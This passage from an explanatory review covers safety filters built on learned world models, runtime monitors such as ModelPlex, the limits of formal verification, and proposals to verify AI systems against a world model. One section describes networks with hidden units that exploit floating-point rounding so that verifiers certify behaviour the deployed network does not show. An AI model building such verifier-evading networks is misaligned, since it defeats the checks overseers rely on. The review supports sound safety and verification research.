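For the test with the real arm, the team recorded 1,300 runs with an open bag of Skittles, including 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets. They also trained a deliberately bad task policy on demonstrations in which the arm lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed to prevent spills. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 of 15 runs, and in three of those it lost a single sweet. A careful policy lost one sweet in 15 runs, with or without the filter.

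The team then replayed a recorded spill with other bags. The filter prevented the spill with Skittles bags of two new colours, but not with two of three kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the old one, and that the transition model wrongly predicted they would move like it. This is a problem for a safety analysis because nothing in the images would show that the predictions no longer apply.

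### A car that jumps to safety

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) examines what a world model predicts where it has no data. A simulated car had to avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle, but no training run showed the car entering the rectangle. The team gave the model a series of actions that would drive the car into the rectangle. As soon as the car reached this unfamiliar region, the predicted images showed it in a safe place elsewhere.

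The model tends to produce states like those in its training data, which had no states with the car inside the rectangle. The calculation of V counts the jump as an escape, so the states before it also receive high values. The safety policy then makes the error worse by choosing the actions with the highest V, which is the selection effect described for Wei and Liu's controller.

Checking whether the predicted state looks familiar does not help, because the state after the jump looks perfectly normal. Seo and colleagues therefore check the step that led to it. They train an *ensemble*, several networks with different random starting weights, to predict the next latent state from the same data. Where the data are plentiful, the networks' predictions agree. Where they are sparse, each network extrapolates differently. Let u be the amount of disagreement, ε a threshold and κ a positive constant.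 The new filter replaces ℓ(z) by

min{ ℓ(z), κ·(ε − u) }

so a step with disagreement above ε counts as a failure. The Bellman equation keeps the lowest value along a future, so one such step makes the whole future unsafe, even if the car appears to be safe afterwards.

The team sets ε by conformal prediction on held-out runs, which guarantees that the filter seldom flags steps like those in the data. The guarantee does not limit how many unfamiliar steps the filter misses, because the team has no unfamiliar steps to calibrate on.

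In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| High uncertainty counts as unsafe | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |

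The plain filter can also increase failures. With a different task policy, trained to imitate safe demonstrations, the arm failed in 44 per cent of runs without a filter and in 51 per cent with the plain one. The plain filter overestimates how safe its own actions are, so it can replace the policy's action with a less safe one. The uncertainty-aware filter reduced failures to 15 per cent, but the arm ran out of time in 28 per cent of runs.

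In the hardware test, a robot arm had to take a block out of a Jenga tower and put it on top. The team trained the world model on 720 recorded runs, including 90 failures. They then replayed 50 recorded command sequences that had brought the tower down, and let each filter intervene. The tower fell in 82 per cent of the replays with the plain filter and in 8 per cent with the uncertainty-aware filter, even though the team had given the plain filter a stricter threshold to make the comparison fair. This is strong evidence that the uncertainty-aware filter stops known bad commands. The replays do not measure how often the arm would complete the task, because recorded commands do not adapt after the filter intervenes. The tower also had the same arrangement of blocks throughout.

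How much the ensemble helps depends on the training data. In another test, a car had to avoid a circle, and the training data contained 1,000 careful runs and 50 random ones. The plain filter classified 30 per cent of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 5 per cent for the uncertainty-aware filter. With 500 random runs, the two filters were equally accurate. Random runs near an obstacle are easy to collect in a simulator, but collecting them with a real robot risks damage.

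### Ensembles that agree and are wrong

An ensemble shows whether the training data determine a prediction, but not whether those data still describe the robot's surroundings. Suppose an engineer trains ten surrogates of the braking car on recordings from dry roads. All ten predict a deceleration of about 5 m/s², even on a wet road, where the car decelerates at only 3 m/s².

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) reproduced this problem in simulation. They trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a car, then added a slippery patch in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The disagreement was about the same inside the patch as outside. It stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle, because the car's positions and actions were similar to those in the training data and only their effect had changed.

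A third type of filter, ACoFi, also failed. It adjusts its threshold when the safety value of an action conflicts with the value calculated one step later. The measured conflict stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the patch. Both values came from training in the same wrong model, so they could agree with each other and still be wrong about the car.

Ensembles can also miss errors when the surroundings have not changed. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested widely used Dreamer-type world models on four simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run. They had each model predict 50 steps ahead, then ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the body positions. The error grew with every step, but the ensemble's disagreement did not. When a prediction started from an unfamiliar state, the disagreement began high and soon fell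 to the level seen for familiar states, while the predicted positions remained wrong.

Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which predictions drift towards latent states that are common in the training data, even when the real body would not go there. The networks agree on these states. The predicted rewards were also consistently too high, probably because the common states were often those of a well-trained policy. In comparable models that use joint positions and speeds instead of images, errors come with high disagreement between the networks.

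Part of the fall in disagreement may be regression to the mean, because the team chose the starting states with the highest disagreement. This cannot explain why disagreement also stayed low for familiar starting states as the error grew. The evidence for the attractor itself is weaker, since it comes from two-dimensional pictures of the latent space that Berger and colleagues call qualitative.

Their results do not contradict the Jenga test. They accept that disagreement is informative about a single step, which is how Seo and colleagues use it. A sudden jump like the car's should therefore still stand out, but a slow drift in which every step looks plausible is more likely to go undetected.

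### Correcting the filter from observed errors

Cao and Bansal use a signal that does not depend on the model being right, which is the difference between what it predicted and what the camera then shows. After each step, their filter compares the predicted latent state ẑₜ with the state zₜ that the encoder computes from the new image:

eₜ = ‖zₜ − ẑₜ‖

This error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery patch. The filter uses the lowest V among all latent states within a radius q of its next prediction. When recent errors are large, q is large and the filter intervenes earlier.

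To set q, the filter takes a quantile of the errors recorded so far. Ordinary conformal prediction is unreliable once the car starts to slip, so Cao and Bansal use *adaptive* conformal inference, which changes the quantile during the run. Let α be the share of steps in which the error may exceed the radius, and αₜ the current setting. The radius is the (1 − αₜ) quantile, and after each step the filter updates

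αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ·(α − missₜ)

where missₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. With their values α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.04 and a step without a miss raises it by 0.01. The setting therefore stays level if one step in five is a miss. Five misses in a row take it from 0.2 to 0, and the filter then uses the largest radius allowed, which the team fixes in advance from calibration runs.

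Without that upper limit on the radius, the share of misses over T steps differs from α by at most

(max{α, 1 − α} + λ) / (T·λ)

which is 17/T for these values. This holds for any sequence of errors, even if the surroundings change. But after 100 steps it still allows misses in 37 per cent of them. With the upper limit, the guarantee is weaker and, like ordinary conformal prediction, requires the run to resemble the calibration runs. For the settings of the hardware test and a run of ten seconds, it comes to this: with a probability of at least 75 per cent, the error exceeds the radius in no more than 56 per cent of steps. A robot can drop something in a single step, so this theorem says little about whether it will fail.

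In Cao and Bansal's experiments, a real robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and a tomato on the floor counted as a failure. They replayed 20 recorded successes and 20 recorded failures with each of four filters in each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs.

| Condition | Recorded failures that the filters prevented |
|---|---|
| Like the training data | Many, with all four filters |
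| Sudden, forceful throw | Many with the new filter and the ensemble, few with the plain filter and ACoFi |
| Camera images two-thirds of a second old | Many with the new filter, half as many with the next best |

The condition with old images is the most informative because the predictions no longer matched the arm's movements, even though each image looked normal and the ensemble's disagreement stayed below its threshold. Replays have the same limitation here as in the Jenga test.

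Cao and Bansal write that their method "is reactive and does not provide formal safety guarantees". The filter can respond only after the model has made an error. On the slippery patch, the car still had room to turn away from the obstacle. On the wet road in the braking example, the correction would come too late, as it did with the runtime monitor.

The comparison also depends on the encoder, which produces the "observed" state. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, describe a cooking robot whose colour camera does not show temperature, so a pan can overheat while the predicted and observed latent states agree. They call this an *estimation gap*. In a *prediction gap*, the camera shows the failure once it happens but gives no sign of it beforehand. For example, a robot tipping a bottle that may be full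 or empty can detect which it is only when liquid runs out.

### When one action can have two outcomes

A prediction gap makes the average in the Bellman equation dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tipping the bottle leads to a state with V = 1 if the bottle is empty and V = −0.5 if it is full, and that the model assigns each case a probability of one half. The average is 0.25, so a filter with a threshold of zero allows the action even though it causes a spill half the time.

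*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) replaces the average with the worst plausible outcome. A second network searches for the changes to the predicted next state that lower V the most. Penalties keep these changes close to the model's prediction and away from states unlike the training data, with both limits set by conformal prediction. Without the limits, the search could find physically impossible disasters, and the filter would reject nearly every action.

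The team tested this on a simulated car whose steering randomly reverses, so that a command to turn right may turn it left. They could calculate the worst case exactly, so they knew which states were unsafe. The new filter missed 4.6 per cent of the unsafe states, compared with 13 per cent for a filter using the average. It also cut failures from 11.4 to 3.8 per cent of test runs, but the share of safe states it wrongly marked unsafe was higher, at 3.7 per cent compared with 0.6. On a real robot arm, the method reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 per cent.

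The worst case covers only outcomes that are plausible under the learned model. A world model trained on both full and empty bottles can predict a spill, but one trained only on empty bottles has no data from which to predict it. Cao and Bansal's slippery patch has the same problem, because nothing in the training data indicated that the car could move faster.

### Safe actions that the filter refuses

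World models can also make a filter too cautious. Nakamura and colleagues trained one on data from a car that only drove straight or turned left. The filter then marked states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right, because the training data contained no right turns. Missing data can therefore make a filter underestimate safety, as it did here, but the filter may also overestimate safety if the data lack a danger.

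Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe has a similar drawback. In a simulated task, Cao and Bansal had an arm put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they introduced mismatches between the model and the simulator, the ensemble filter had the fewest failures, but it flagged so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled and did not finish the task.

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) traced excess caution to the encoder. If the encoder maps a safe scene and a dangerous scene to the same latent state, no filter that uses only this state can distinguish them. A filter that may let through only a few dangerous actions then has to block safe ones too.

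To measure this, they group similar latent states and actions into cells. Suppose a cell contains nine safe recorded actions and one dangerous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse the dangerous action only by refusing all ten. The *overlap* is the share of safe recorded actions that fall in such mixed cells, which is the smallest share this kind of filter can refuse while still refusing every recorded dangerous action.

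The test used a simulated ball that a planner pushes through a maze with one movable block. The planner's world model had learned from images without any safety labels. When its latent states were divided into 100 cells, 96 to 97 per cent of the safe actions shared a cell with a dangerous action. For a separate encoder trained only on safety labels, the figure was 44 to 46 per cent. These percentages fall when the cells are smaller, so they can be used to compare encoders at the same cell size but not as absolute rates.

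Mootz and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers, which can distinguish cases within a cell, and set each to allow about 2 per cent of dangerous actions. The filter based on the planner's latent state refused 30 per cent of safe actions, compared with 16 per cent for the filter with its own encoder. They then ran the planner with each filter, using a slightly different classifier for the separate encoder. The ball could reach the goal in 109 of the 150 episodes, and the goal rates count only those 109.

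| Filter | Goals reached | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Planner's latent state | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 6% | 1% |

The separate encoder prevented most collisions without reducing the number of goals reached, although it allowed more contacts with walls than the more cautious filter. Adding the safety labels to the world model's training hardly helped, and that version reached only 32 per cent of the goals. These results come from one simulated maze and one world model.

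Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same push safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The block was visible in the images, but the planner's encoder had discarded it, so the filter gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair. It refused both pushes in 484 pairs and allowed both in the other 116.

The same loss of information therefore caused both false alarms and missed dangers. The filter met its overall target of allowing 2 per cent of dangerous actions, but it allowed 15 per cent of those in which the block was the danger. With the separate encoder, it allowed 3 per cent of them. As with the dry and wet roads, the calibration controls only the average, so a filter can meet its target mainly by catching dangers from walls. A separate encoder can restore the information about the block only because the camera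 sees the block, and no encoder could do so for a block hidden from view.

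## The assumptions between a surrogate proof and a physical claim

The racing car crashed because its scanner misread shiny surfaces, and the brake went outside its computed limits after a software change. In such cases, a safety proof can be correct and the machine still unsafe, because one of the proof's assumptions is false. Writing out in full the argument from "the surrogate is safe" to "the machine is safe" shows how many assumptions it needs.

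Let R be the region of states and actions in which the surrogate's error is at most e. The software reports that no run of the surrogate from a start in X₀ enters U, even with an error of up to e added at every step. If the software is sound, this holds for the networks it analysed. If the machine runs the same controller network, and its sensors, clock and actuators behave as modelled, the proof covers its actions. If the machine also starts in X₀, meets only the assumed disturbances and stays in R, it never enters U. If the plant has not changed since the engineer took her measurements, this conclusion applies to the machine as it is today. If U also contains every harmful state, the machine is safe.

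| Assumption | What can support it | A case where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier is sound, also in its arithmetic | Proof, or a second program that checks the result | Taxiing aircraft: verification tools refuted a few of the error ranges behind the continuous analysis |
| The analysed networks are the deployed ones | Proof, if software produces the running code from the verified model; otherwise a comparison of files and outputs | Simulated vehicle: planning with a slightly wrong copy of the network led to a collision |
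| The error bound holds on a stated region | Proof relative to equations; statistics or experiment for a physical plant | Glucose: a network with an ordinary test error had the effect of insulin backwards |
| The real loop stays in that region | Proof by induction, or a run-time check | World model: a simulated car entered a rectangle that no training run had entered |
| Sensing, timing and actuation behave as modelled | Bench tests, statistics, run-time checks | Racing car: missing laser rays; robot arm: images two-thirds of a second old |
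| The start and the disturbances lie in the assumed sets | A check before each start, and records of past disturbances | Test track: GPS errors shifted the car's starting position |
| The plant has not changed since the data were taken | Repeated measurements, run-time checks | Brake: a doubled controller gain |
| The unsafe set captures the harm | Hazard analysis, accident records, human review | Wheeled robot in simulation: the theorem covered only the average path, which can clear a wall that single runs hit |

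A proof can settle questions about the software, but claims about the sensors and the plant need measurements, and choosing the unsafe set takes judgement. That choice may matter most in practice. Nancy Leveson, in a column quoted on egdaylight's blog, writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". In the braking example, if the unsafe set includes only hitting the wall, a proof that the car stops in time does not rule out a collision with the car behind.

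An engineer can often replace an assumption with a weaker one. Everett treats sensor noise and unknown starting conditions as sets of possible inputs, and the software proves the requirement for every input in the set. The engineer no longer has to assume that the sensor is exact, only that its error stays within the set. But if the set allows errors of up to 5 cm, the proof does not cover a scanner that reads 5 m when the wall is 1 m away.

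### Rounding errors and the deployed network

Verification software usually treats a network as a function of real numbers, but computers use *floating-point* numbers, which keep only about 7 or 16 significant digits. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. For example, in the 16-digit format, working from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

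Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this into an attack. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added a hidden unit that computes such a sum. The unit changes the network's answers if the result reveals a particular precision or order of addition. One of these networks classified 98.11 per cent of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. The team tested eight verifiers on four kinds of hidden unit, and every verifier failed on the same two. One of those two never changed the network's answers in any of the eight computing environments tested, so such a change has been shown to be possible but has not yet occurred.

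These networks were built to deceive. An ordinary controller has no unit that turns a rounding error into a different action, and an engineer can usually allow for errors in the seventh digit by slightly enlarging the error bound. But rounding is a concern even without sabotage, mainly where the proved margin is close to zero. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, also searched an existing network and efficiently found inputs that refute a verifier's claims.

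According to Szász and colleagues, the problem disappears if the machine always adds in the same order. The verifier can then follow that order, with the same precision and rounding, and its bounds hold for the deployed network. Processors that work on many sums in parallel may change the order from run to run, so a small controller on a simple processor is easier to verify in this respect. For models written as equations, *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes a project that produces the running controller from the verified model. The project includes a verified program that checks the safety proof, as well as proofs about the rounding.

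The surrogate usually doesn't run on the machine, but the verification software must still analyse the same copy of it that the engineer used to measure the error bound.

### Is the argument circular?

The error bound holds only in R, but the engineer needs it to show that the plant stays in R. The argument avoids circularity by going one step at a time. If the plant is in R at one step, she can use the bound to show that it is still in R at the next.

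She chooses a set S of states such that the states in S, together with the controller's actions there, lie inside R. The set must also have this property:

**For every x in S, every state within e of g(x, c(x)) is also in S.**

Suppose the plant is in S at step k. The bound holds there, so the plant's next state lies within e of the surrogate's prediction, and by the property that state is also in S. The bound therefore holds at step k + 1, and the same reasoning applies at every later step, so a plant that starts in S never leaves it. Each step uses the bound only at the plant's current state, which is already known to be in S.

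The property involves g, c and e but not f, so software can check it without the plant. If S also excludes U, the plant is safe for as long as it runs.

As an example, let x be a car's distance from the centre of its lane, in metres. Suppose the surrogate and controller together give a next position of 0.8x, and the surrogate's error is at most 0.1 m when the car is within 1 m of the centre. Let S contain all positions within 0.5 m of the centre. From the edge of S, the car ends up at most 0.8 · 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5 m from the centre, so it stays in S.

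With an error bound of 0.25 m, the argument fails. A car 1 m from the centre could reach 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05 m, where nobody has measured the error. A set that extends w metres to each side has the required property only if 0.8w + 0.25 ≤ w, so w must be at least 1.25 m. No such set fits inside the region with data. The real car may well stay within 1 m, but the engineer can't prove it without a better surrogate, a controller that corrects more strongly, or measurements from further out.

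Proofs that follow the reachable sets for N steps rely on the same induction. Each set must avoid U and, together with the controller's actions, lie inside R. The induction covers only the states at the time steps. To rule out the state leaving S and returning between two steps, the engineer needs a limit on how fast the state can change.

### Bounds measured under another controller

The induction requires the error bound to hold in every state of S. A statistical bound allows exceptions, and how often they occur depends on which states the closed loop visits.

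Suppose a human driver recorded the data for the lane surrogate and stayed within 0.2 m of the centre in 99 per cent of the steps. The surrogate's error is at most 0.1 m in 99 per cent of the recorded steps, but it could still be 0.3 m everywhere beyond 0.2 m from the centre. If the new controller lets the car drift to 0.4 m, the next position could be 0.8 · 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.62 m, which is outside S. A single step that exceeds the error bound can therefore break the induction, and the proof then gives no information about the later steps.

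How much the miss rate can rise depends on how much the two controllers differ. If the new controller visits every set of states and actions at most r times as often as the old one did, a miss rate of 1 per cent becomes at most r per cent. With r = 20, up to one step in five could exceed the bound. If the new controller visits states that the old one never visited, no such r exists. To calculate r, the engineer would have to know where the new closed loop goes, which is what she wanted to prove. The charge of circularity is therefore correct for statistical bounds derived from another controller's data.

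Xiao and colleagues collected their real driving data with fixed commands that made the car circle on an empty floor. They note that such data can come from many sources, because the model of the car's motion does not depend on the controller. A steering command does have the same effect in a given state whichever controller sends it, but the model's average error depends on the controller, because the error may be small on circles and larger when the car swerves around an obstacle. Data from circling therefore cannot establish the error limits that their theorem assumes.

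The engineer can instead collect calibration runs with the final controller. If she bounds the largest deviation over each run, she doesn't need the induction, because one probability covers every step. She has to repeat the runs whenever she changes the controller, and she has no guarantee during the first ones.

### How failure probabilities add up

Often several assumptions are statistical at once. Suppose that in any one run, the error bound fails with a probability of 5 per cent, the limits on sensor noise with 2 per cent and the limits on disturbances with 1 per cent. The proof covers a run only if none of them fails. The probability that at least one fails is at most the sum, here 8 per cent:

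P(A or B or C) ≤ P(A) + P(B) + P(C)

This rule, the *union bound*, holds whether or not the failures are independent. The sum counts a run with two failures twice, so the true probability can be lower. It is 7.8 per cent if the failures are independent, and 5 per cent if the sensor and disturbance limits fail only in runs where the error bound also fails.

The rule also applies to time steps. A controller that acts 20 times a second takes 1,000 steps in 50 seconds. If a bound fails with a probability of 0.1 per cent at each step, these probabilities add up to 100 per cent, so there is no guarantee. Even if the failures were independent, the probability of at least one would be 63 per cent.

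If an engineer wants the total failure probability of four statistical assumptions to be at most 1 per cent, she can allow 0.25 per cent for each. With conformal prediction, that requires at least 399 calibration runs per assumption. Lowering the total to one in a million requires about four million runs per assumption.

Some guarantees combine two kinds of chance, such as "with 95 per cent confidence, fewer than 1 per cent of runs exceed the bound". The chance that a single new run exceeds the bound is then at most 6 per cent, the sum of the two risks. Across a fleet of a thousand cars, the 1 per cent applies to each run separately, but the 5 per cent applies to the calibration data, which the engineer collected once. If those data were misleading, the bound may fail often on every car in the fleet.

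Other assumptions have no number to add, because nobody knows the probability that a supplier will change the brake's software or that the unsafe set omits some kind of harm. If the engineer adds up the three figures above and reports a safety probability of 92 per cent, that figure holds only if all her other assumptions are true.

### Checking the model while the machine runs

An engineer can check some assumptions while the system is running. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) derive such checks, called *monitors*, from a verified model and prove each one correct. Their running example is a water tank whose level x must stay between 0 and a maximum m. A controller measures the level at least once every ε seconds and sets the flow f, which is positive when the tank fills. In the model, the level changes at the rate f, and the controller may choose any flow from −1 to (m − x)/ε.

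If the only check were whether the level is still below m, it would fail only after the tank had overflowed. ModelPlex therefore uses three earlier checks. In the table, the maximum level m is 10, the current level is 9.5 and ε is one second.

| Monitor | What it checks | In the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Whether the verified model permits the chosen action | The flow may be at most 0.5 |
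| Prediction monitor | Whether the action stays safe until the next measurement, even if the plant deviates from the model by a limited amount | If the real flow can be 0.1 higher than intended, the limit is 0.4 |
| Model monitor | Whether the model can explain the change from the last measurement to this one | After one second at a flow of 0.4, the level should be 9.9 |

If the controller commands a flow of 0.8, the controller monitor replaces this command with one that Mitsch and Platzer have proved safe in the model. The controller itself therefore doesn't need to be verified and could, for example, be a neural network too large to analyse.

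They also prove that if a run starts in an allowed state and every pair of successive measurements passes the model monitor, the current state is safe. This proof is also by induction, but a measurement at each step replaces the error bound. The proof covers the run only up to the latest measurement.

With a surrogate g and an error bound e, the model monitor is easy to write down. After each action uₖ, the machine checks whether

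‖xₖ₊₁ − g(xₖ, uₖ)‖ ≤ e

which takes one evaluation of the network. Real measurements never match an exact prediction, so the engineer has to include sensor noise in the limit. Mitsch and Platzer do this by building sensor noise, clock drift and disturbances into the model before they prove it safe. They also evaluate their monitors with *interval arithmetic*, which replaces each number by a lower and an upper limit, so rounding can make a monitor stricter but never more lenient.

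When the model monitor fails, a fallback action, such as closing the inflow, takes over. The tank is still safe at that moment if the prediction monitor passed at the previous step and the deviation stayed within its limit. Mitsch and Platzer state that safety cannot be guaranteed after that unless the deviation remains limited, and that without a limit the fallback is only the best available attempt to reduce the danger.

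The fallback must also work despite whatever has gone wrong. If the inflow valve is stuck open, the model monitor detects that the level is rising too fast, but a command to close the valve has no effect.

Now take the braking car, with the verified range of 5 to 7 m/s² and a decision every 0.1 seconds. The controller monitor lets the car continue without braking only if

d ≥ 0.1·v + v²/10

At 20 m/s this distance is 42 m, so the monitor would override the controller that waits until 36 m, which was safe in the surrogate but not on the road.

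A monitor can test only the parts of the model that the run has used so far, so on the wet road the first check fails only after the brakes are on, which is too late. Briefly testing the brakes 100 m before the wall would reveal the deceleration of 3 m/s² in time, because the car needs 66.7 m to stop at that rate.

In the hallway experiment, a monitor with an accurate position estimate could have detected the missing laser rays. But a car that stopped at every reflection might never have reached the end of the hallway. Mitsch and Platzer regard frequent alarms as a sign that the model needs revision.

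### Why the last step is never a theorem

Measurements and monitors make the claim about the machine more credible, but they do not prove it mathematically. Philosophers and computer scientists argued about this long before engineers used learned surrogates.

On 5 October 1960, the American missile warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet attack after its radar picked up reflections from the rising moon. Officials did not believe the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith concludes that a correctness proof for the station's program would not have prevented the false alarm. A program is based on a model of the world that leaves most things out. A proof shows that the program agrees with a specification written in terms of the same model, which is why Smith prefers "relative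 consistency" to "correctness". No theory covers the relation between the model and the world, and this is where the warning system failed.

Smith adds that a simulation doesn't test this relation either, because the simulator is also based on a model. Wei and Liu's 200 drives inside their own network are an extreme example. The specification can be wrong too. Smith describes a program that is supposed to find two numbers whose product is C, but always returns 1 and C. It meets the specification but is useless, much like the simulated drones that scored well on verified safety by hardly moving.

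James Fetzer's *Program Verification* (1988) applies a similar argument to the program itself. An algorithm is a logical structure, so we can prove statements about it. A program is a causal model of that structure, and what it does depends on a physical machine. Fetzer concludes that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility". In the digit networks of Szász and colleagues, for example, the same weights give different answers on different computers.

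Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that only statements about closed systems, such as mathematics, can be proved true. Models of nature, such as those that predict how contaminants spread through groundwater from a waste site, are open because their inputs are incompletely known and the measurements themselves rest on assumptions. Observations that match a model's predictions support the model but do not prove it, since a different model could have made the same predictions.

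Two errors can also cancel. Suppose a surrogate of the braking car assumes a deceleration of 6 m/s² instead of the true 5, and a braking delay of a third of a second that the real car does not have. At 20 m/s it predicts a stopping distance of 33.3 + 6.7 = 40 m, which is correct. At 30 m/s it predicts 75 + 10 = 85 m, but the real car needs 90 m. A single test at 30 m/s would refute the surrogate, however many tests at 20 m/s had confirmed it. This is why Oreskes and colleagues value the diversity of observations as well as their number.

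They also criticise modellers who tune a model on one part of the data and call a match with the rest "verification". The first comparison usually fails, so the modellers adjust the model again, which makes the remaining data part of the tuning. The same happens when an engineer retrains a surrogate each time it does badly on the test data.

Fetzer's article provoked sharp replies. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that published it, objects that program verification never aimed at an absolute guarantee. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, counters the claim that verification is impossible with a specification that is always true. Every program meets it, and the proof takes one step. This refutes the claim as worded, but it does not refute Fetzer's point about physical machines, because nobody would rely on such a specification.

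Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that the argument works only against somebody who would stop testing once a proof exists. Paulson also points out that E = mc² is a mathematical theorem that relates to dramatic real-world effects. However, physicists trust the equation because experiments support the theory from which they derive it. Paulson prefers Avra Cohn's critique, published a year after Fetzer's, of claims that exaggerate what has been verified.

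Smith and Fetzer are right about the logic, but the same logic applies to the claim that a bridge will carry its load, and engineers still calculate the strength of bridges. Cohn's complaint matters more in practice for learned surrogates. A paper that proves a controller safe for a neural network model of the plant, and then calls the controller safe without qualification, omits most of the assumptions in the table.

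A proof does remove doubt about whether the assumptions are sufficient to rule out a collision. An engineer who trusts her surrogate, error bound, sensors and brakes still doesn't know whether some rare starting state leads to a collision. Once she has a proof, a collision from a permitted start can only mean that an assumption was false. This helps narrow down the cause of an accident. When verified controllers crashed in the hallway, the proofs had already ruled out a crash under the modelled conditions, so the cause had to be a difference between the model and the hallway, or an error in the verification.

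A proof also makes the other sources of doubt explicit. Smith acknowledges that trying to prove a program correct forces people to state their model in full and often uncovers errors. To prove that the car stops within 40 m, the engineer has to write down that its deceleration is between 5 and 7 m/s². Somebody can then test this assumption on a wet road in an afternoon, whereas a thousand successful stops on a dry road would not show whether it holds on a wet one. But the engineer can write down only the assumptions that occur to her. Smith sees no reason to think that a formal specification of the 1960 warning system would have mentioned the moon.

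## Proposals to verify AI systems against a world model

Some researchers want to extend this kind of argument from cars and robots to advanced AI systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that the developer of a sufficiently dangerous AI system should have to supply quantitative evidence that it is safe, and that tests alone cannot provide enough. Their examples include a self-driving car, a medical adviser and a "climate agent" that designs ways to stabilise the climate. Two of the 17 authors also work on control. Alessandro Abate works on neural abstractions, and Clark Barrett works on image generators for taxiing aircraft.

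### A certificate relative to a model

The proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. It can be a neural network, a set of equations or a computer program. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a certificate that the AI system meets the specification, relative to the world model. In the notation of the braking example, the world model is g, the specification fixes the unsafe set U, and the AI system is the controller c.

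The certificate can be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or a proved upper limit on the probability that it does. Where neither is possible, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an estimate of this limit that converges as the computation continues. Such an estimate may still be very inaccurate when the developer has to decide whether to release the system.

They add the condition that the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, if feasible, over-approximate these effects. With an over-approximation, the proof transfers to the real system by the same induction as for the braking car. Without one, the certificate applies only to the world model, just as Wei and Liu's theorem applies only to their network.

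The verifier has its own scale, from 0 to 10. The lower levels consist of tests, Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. A strong guarantee requires at least Level 8. This scale covers only the step from the AI system to the world model. The taxiing proofs would rank high on it, even though a network generated every image.

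The verifier only has to check what the AI system proposes to do, much as the controller monitor does for the water tank, so the system itself can stay a black box. This avoids a major obstacle in the control cases, where the software had to analyse the controller's network over whole regions of states. A program of a few hundred lines can check a finished proof, but a person or another AI system has to find a proof for each new proposal.

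### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Levels 2 and 3 use *causal models*, which predict the effects of changing a variable, not only what usually accompanies the change. The last column of the table below adds the closest case from control engineering.

| Level | World model | Closest case in control |
|---|---|---|
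| 0 | None; the assumptions remain hidden in the training data and the code | A controller that engineers have only test-driven |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Wei and Liu's vehicle network; robot world models |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people can test by checking how much credence it gives to models from the scientific literature | None |
| 3 | Causal models with probabilities, fully audited by human experts | The racing car's hand-written equations, which have no probabilities |
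| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of the fundamental laws of physics | None |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A limit on the output, such as a steering angle of at most 15 degrees |

Most surrogates in the control cases are at Level 1. An engineer can run them and analyse them with software, but cannot identify their assumptions by inspecting them.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect that engineers can reach Level 4 or 5 with a hand-written model when they know or control the setting. Their examples, from 2020, include work by Ivanov and colleagues on self-driving cars. But writing a model by hand is not enough to reach Level 4. The simple scanner model for the Ivanov group's racing car left out the missing rays, and the team would have needed a proof that the model covers everything the laser and the walls can do.

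Even a Level 4 model needs facts that don't follow from the laws of physics, such as whether a particular road is wet today. The engineer can leave this unspecified, but then the car has to brake as early on a dry road as on a wet one. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for combining stronger models of the machine's own parts with weaker models of its interactions with people.

Level 5 avoids the problem because its claim is narrower. The steering limit holds on every road because it concerns only the controller's output, but a car that stays within the limit can still hit a wall.

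### What if the world model is wrong?

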